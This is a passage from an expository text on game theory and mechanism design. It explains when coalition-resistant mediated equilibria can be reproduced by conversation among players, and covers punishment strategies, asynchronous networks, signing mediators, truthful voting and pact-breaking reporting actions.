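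With more than 3k players, the same conversation works for any payoffs under which the mediated plan is an equilibrium. With 2k or fewer players and no cryptography, even an approximate version is impossible in general, and neither a punishment strategy nor a broadcast channel helps. Impossibility here means that at least one mediated equilibrium cannot be reproduced, though others may be. In Example A with k = 2, there are five players, too few for the first row, but the senders can still report directly to the receiver.

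Abraham and colleagues prove several of the limits by turning known problems in distributed computing into games. In one game with three players and k = 1, each player gets a random bit and chooses either to be "good" and output a bit or to be "bad". The good players succeed if at least two of them output the same bit, which must match their starting bit if those players all started with the same one. Good players who output that bit then get 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the good players fail, they get 0 and bad players get 16.

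A mediator who announces the majority bit makes this easy, and everyone gets 1. Without a mediator, a dishonest player can tell each of the other two something different. Whatever conversation the players use, at least one of them can make the other two fail with probability at least 1/6, which gives that player an expected payoff of at least 16/6, or about 2.7. A broadcast channel prevents this because everyone hears the same message.

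If players talk privately instead of using a mediator, and have no punishment strategy, broadcast channel or cryptography, they can be sure of withstanding only coalitions of less than a third of the players, compared with less than half when a mediator uses majority rule.

### The secret game

A three-player game from the 2008 paper illustrates a difficulty with punishment strategies. A secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each player holds one share of it, and any two shares reveal it. Each player then outputs 0 or 1.

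- If all three output the secret, each gets 1.
- A player who does not output the secret gets −3.
- A player who outputs the secret when someone else does not gets 2.

So each player wants to learn the secret and would prefer that the others did not. A mediator can collect the shares, check that they are consistent and tell everyone the secret, which gives honest players 1 each. If the shares are inconsistent, the mediator sends 0 to everyone.

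If one player lies about their share, the shares are no longer consistent, so the mediator sends 0 and the other two players output 0. The liar has learned nothing and has two options.

| Liar's output | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −1/2 |

Lying therefore yields at most −1/2. By the same calculation, always outputting 0 is a punishment strategy, since a player with only one share gets at most −1/2 against it.

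### Why a fixed deadline fails

Suppose the players drop the mediator, all send each other their shares at the same time, and threaten to output 0 if the shares do not fit together. A player who sends a false share still receives two true ones, and so learns the secret before the others can carry out the threat. The liar gets 1 if the secret is 0, since everyone then outputs 0, and gets 2 if the secret is 1. The average is 1.5, which is more than an honest player gets, so the threat does not deter lying.

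Adding rounds does not help if the conversation always ends within some fixed number of them. By the end, every player must know the secret, or some player would sometimes output the wrong number. Let b be the earliest round by which all three players always know it. Then some player, say player 1, can reach the end of round b − 1 with a history that fits both possible secrets.

From round b on, player 3 can send messages that fit the wrong secret while player 2 honestly sends messages that fit the true one. Player 1 cannot tell this from the reverse case, in which the secret is the other number, player 3 is honest and player 2 is lying. No response by player 1 is certain to be right in both cases, so in at least one the liar has some chance of getting 2 instead of 1. The liar risks nothing, because the others' messages in round b already reveal the secret and do not depend on the lie.

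In 2003, Ben-Porath gave a proof that three players can replace a mediator if there is a punishment strategy. His proof used a conversation of bounded length. Abraham and colleagues point out that the proof must therefore be wrong, although the claim is true.

The way out is to keep everyone unsure which round matters. In the 2006 protocol by Abraham and colleagues, the players receive fresh shares at every stage. With probability α these encode the real secret, and otherwise they encode a recognizable dummy. The players exchange shares and go on to the next stage if it was a dummy. If anyone holds back a share, the conversation stops for good. (A mediator hands out the shares at first, and the players then learn to do this themselves.)

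In the secret game, a player who holds back gets at most 2 if the stage was real and at most −1/2 if it was a dummy. The player gains nothing by holding back if 2α − (1 − α)/2 ≤ 1, that is, if α is at most 0.6. With α = 0.6, the conversation lasts 1.7 stages on average. If the payoff for being the only one to know were 1,000 instead of 2, α could be at most about 0.0015, and the conversation would last at least 667 stages on average.

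The designer therefore has to know the payoffs, or at least a limit on them. For more than 2k players, the 2008 results include a protocol whose average length does not grow with the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues prove that the average length must grow with the payoffs when there are 2k or fewer players.

### How the two standards fare

The thresholds are the same for k-resilience and strong k-resilience, and the impossibility proofs, as noted earlier, cover both at once.

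The positive results need a separate proof for each standard, even when the numerical conditions are the same. The strong version requires more of the conversation, but it also assumes more about the mediated equilibrium. A method of replacing the mediator with conversation that preserves strong k-resilience might therefore not preserve k-resilience, and the reverse can also happen.

### Slow networks and credible behavior

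These results assume that the conversation proceeds in rounds, so that everybody notices a missing message. On the internet, a silent player may be a colluder or may have a slow connection. Since k players might stay silent on purpose, the others have to proceed after hearing from n − k players. Of these, k may be lying, which leaves n − 2k honest ones. Correcting k false shares takes 2k + 1 honest players, so n must be above 4k. Resisting two colluders therefore takes nine players, whereas seven are enough if messages arrive on time.

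This count only roughly explains the limit, but the limit itself is exact. An earlier result showed that more than 4k players are enough, and Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that with 4k or fewer, some mediated equilibria cannot be reproduced. With a punishment strategy, more than 3k players are enough, according to Geffner and Tennenholtz.

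Geffner and Halpern's proof also shows why testing only the largest coalitions is not enough. They construct a protocol that protects private information from every coalition of exactly t members but leaks it to smaller ones. The protocol announces the players' secrets after the calculation. Any t colluders can already work out each honest player's secret from the result, so they learn nothing new from the announcement, but a smaller coalition does learn something.

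Another gap is that a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. For example, one player can extort a dollar by threatening to destroy the world. The punishment in the secret game has a milder form of this weakness. A player who expects everyone else to output 0 gets −1 on average by also outputting 0 and −1/2 by outputting 1, so the punishers would prefer not to punish.

A *sequential equilibrium* rules this out by requiring players to act in their own interest after every history, given reasonable beliefs about what happened. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that the thresholds of 3k for conversations in rounds and 4k for slow networks still hold under this requirement, for both standards. For k = 1 in rounds, earlier work by Gerardi needed five players, and this result needs four.

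A coalition that sees someone else has also broken the rules might conclude that the honest players' calculation has failed and try to profit from the confusion. To prevent this, the proof gives coalitions "paranoid" beliefs, in which each coalition thinks that anyone who sent a wrong message sent it only to coalition members. The coalition then believes that the other players' calculation is still working, so it sees nothing to gain from deviating. These beliefs are consistent with the equilibrium, which is all the definition requires, but real colluders might believe something else.

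### Mediators that act for the players

A conversation can at best do what a mediator who gives advice could do, and in some games that is not enough. In the car market, a mediator can ignore the reports, which leaves coalitions of sellers nothing to manipulate. But when coalition members choose actions themselves, there may be no plan that resists coalitions. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. As Liu and colleagues show, any plan in which a player sometimes cooperates lets that player gain by defecting. Mutual defection, as noted earlier, is not 2-resilient, because both players would gain by cooperating together. A lottery run by a mediator does not change this.

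Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, use this game to introduce a stronger mediator that can play for those who sign. If both players sign, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one signs, it defects on that player's behalf. A player who refuses alone gets at most 1 instead of 4, and no pair of actions gives both players more than 4. So no coalition can deviate from signing in a way that benefits all its members. Signing does not meet the strong standard, though, because the two can agree that one defects while the other cooperates, which gives the defector 6.

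This mediator influences players by making a promise that depends on who else has signed. It cannot fine anyone, forbid any action or force anyone to sign. The result is a *mediated equilibrium* if signing is a best choice for each player when all the others sign.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* gives an example with n jobs and two machines, where each job wants to finish quickly. The left machine always delays a job by slightly more than 1, say 1.1. The right machine delays each job by 1 if all n jobs use it, and otherwise causes no delay. Each job does better on the right whatever the others do, so they all go there and have a delay of 1. Now suppose jobs can sign an agreement that lets a mediator choose their machines. If all of them sign, the mediator sends one randomly chosen job to the left and the rest to the right. If any job refuses, it sends all the signed jobs to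 the right. With ten jobs, each has an expected delay of 0.11 if all sign, while a job that refuses alone has a delay of at least 1.

This mediator also resists coalitions whose members can pay one another. If a group of two or more refuses the mediator, it must put one of its own members on the left machine to keep the cost on the right machine at zero. The group's total cost is then at least 1.1, while under the mediator the total cost of all ten jobs is at most 1.1. The strong standard fails again, because a group member who stays on the right has zero cost.

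According to Davis and colleagues, a theorem by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz generalizes the example. In any symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, a mediator of this kind can achieve the best total outcome and keep it stable against coalitions. But without symmetry, when jobs have different sizes and the machines' costs can take any form, the worst case with a mediator is no better than without one.

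In the car market only the receiver acts, so only the receiver can sign up to have the mediator act for them. This changes nothing when there are two actions, but with more it makes the receiver's test easier to pass. In the earlier example with three states and actions a, b and c, obeying gave a total of 11 and always playing c gave 10, but a receiver who heard "a" wanted to play b. A receiver who signs up never hears "a", because the mediator plays the action for them. The receiver gets 11 by signing up and at most 10 by refusing, so they sign up.

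Mediators can also differ in what they observe. In Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators*, a mediator may observe the actions of players who did not sign, as a router observes the traffic that passes through it. *Group Dominant Strategies* requires the very strong guarantee that, whatever the other players do, no group can deviate jointly in a way that benefits all its members. A mediator who observes only who signed can provide this guarantee in almost no game besides the Prisoner's Dilemma.

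A fully informed mediator who can also promise payments does much better. In games where players have the same options and those who choose the same action get the same payoff, the mediator can secure the outcome that is best for the worst-off player. The payments cost nothing, because the mediator owes them only if somebody departs from the plan.

### Punishing voters who lie

Truthful voting is harder to achieve with three or more candidates than in the two-option votes described earlier. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorships are then the only rules under which no voter ever gains by lying. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, avoid this result by letting a mediator vote on behalf of those who sign up and punish those who do not.

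In the first example, three voters rank five options, with ranks worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first to last. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c, d, e, voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, d, e, and voter 3 ranks them d, c, b, a, e.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 1 reports a, e, c, d, b | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Voters 2 and 3 respond with e, d, c, b, a | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

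Voter 1's lie would make option a win instead of b. If the mediator holds the other two votes and will answer any lie with the third row, lying leads to e, the worst option for everyone, so voter 1 prefers to tell the truth.

A single liar is easy to punish because the others are usually a large majority, but a coalition can be harder. Suppose five voters each vote for one of four options. Two want a, and the others want b, c and d respectively but all rank a last. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes. The three who rank a last can instead agree on b and win three to two, and the other two cannot stop them. Peleg and Procaccia know of no common voting rule that avoids this problem.

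They therefore design new rules. Under a given rule, an outcome is safe exactly when no coalition both can and wants to replace it. Which coalitions can replace it depends on whether the mediator sees only who refused or also how they vote. One family of rules that works is the feasible elimination procedures, which repeatedly strike out an option that enough voters rank last and set those voters aside. *Implementation by Mediated Equilibrium* (2007) characterizes the social choice rules for which a mediator can make the coalition-resistant equilibrium outcomes exactly the desired ones, which also rules out coalition-resistant equilibria with unwanted outcomes.

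The punishments depend on complete information. The mediator can threaten voter 1 with e only if whoever set it up knows that voter 1 hates e. That assumption may be realistic for a committee whose members know each other well, but not for a review site.

### Adding actions that break up a pact

A designer who controls payoffs can give members of a coalition a reason to betray each other. In Geffner and Tennenholtz's pirate game, the option to betray one's partner made a pact unstable. Their main theorem is that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs *semi-strong* by adding new actions. In a semi-strong equilibrium, any pact that benefits all its members gives at least one of them a reason to break it.

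When each player's equilibrium action is certain, one extra action, "report", is enough. In the pirates' original game, payoffs range from 0 to 150, and the new payoffs are as follows.

- If one pirate reports and another has defected, the reporter gets 151, the defector gets −1 and a loyal pirate gets 100 as usual.
- If one pirate reports and nobody has defected, the reporter gets −1 and the others get 100.
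- If two or more report, everyone who did not cooperate gets −1, including the reporters.

Two pirates who agree to defect get 150 each, but either can get 151 by reporting the other, so no agreement to defect is stable. In equilibrium everyone cooperates and nobody uses the new reporting actions, so Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest that the designer could even bluff about offering them.

The construction is harder when the equilibrium involves lotteries, because an unusual action may be the result of an honest draw. The designer then lets players bet on what others will do, and sets the stakes so that any profitable pact gives at least one member a reason to bet against a partner or to change their own action. If players' private information is independent, no other equilibrium of the new game is better for any player than the original one. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker, and says only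 that no group of two or more players has a higher total payoff in another equilibrium than in the original.

The extra actions also lower the number of players needed for a conversation. With them, a protocol that otherwise resists only lone deviators resists coalitions of any size in the semi-strong sense. Geffner and Tennenholtz say that three players are then enough when messages arrive on time, and four when they do not.

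Like coalition-proofness, this scheme protects only against pacts that the members cannot enforce. One person who controls two of the pirates gets 300 if both defect but only 150 if one reports the other, so the scheme does not protect against fake or hijacked accounts. The designer must also be able to change payoffs, which the mediator in the car market cannot do.

### Settling for the smallest temptation

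A designer without these powers may face a game in which no plan resists all coalitions. Even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist with three players. But some plan always leaves coalitions the least to gain, and Liu and colleagues look for such a plan. They call it a *minimum average-strong equilibrium* when they average a coalition's gain over its members. If no coalition has a positive average gain under this plan, it meets the total-gain standard.

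In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can gain 2 by defecting alone from mutual cooperation, and a pair can gain 3 each by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation. The plan that leaves players the least to gain by deviating is a lottery in which both cooperate with probability 0.2 and otherwise exactly one does, chosen with equal probability. Each player then expects 3.2. A player who always defects instead gains 0.8 on average, as does each member of a pair that always cooperates, and any plan that reduces one of these gains raises the other. The sign-up mediator gets the players 4 each and leaves no temptation to deviate, but it needs the power to act for them.

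The substitute is also hard to compute in large games. Even if players can only deviate alone, finding a close approximation is NP-hard for games with many players and a compact description. The running time of Liu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players, but it does with a measure of how far the network of influence between players is from a tree. Under a standard conjecture about computation, no algorithm can avoid that growth. The method is therefore practical when each player's payoff depends on a few neighbours in a network close to a tree, but not when everyone's action affects everyone else.
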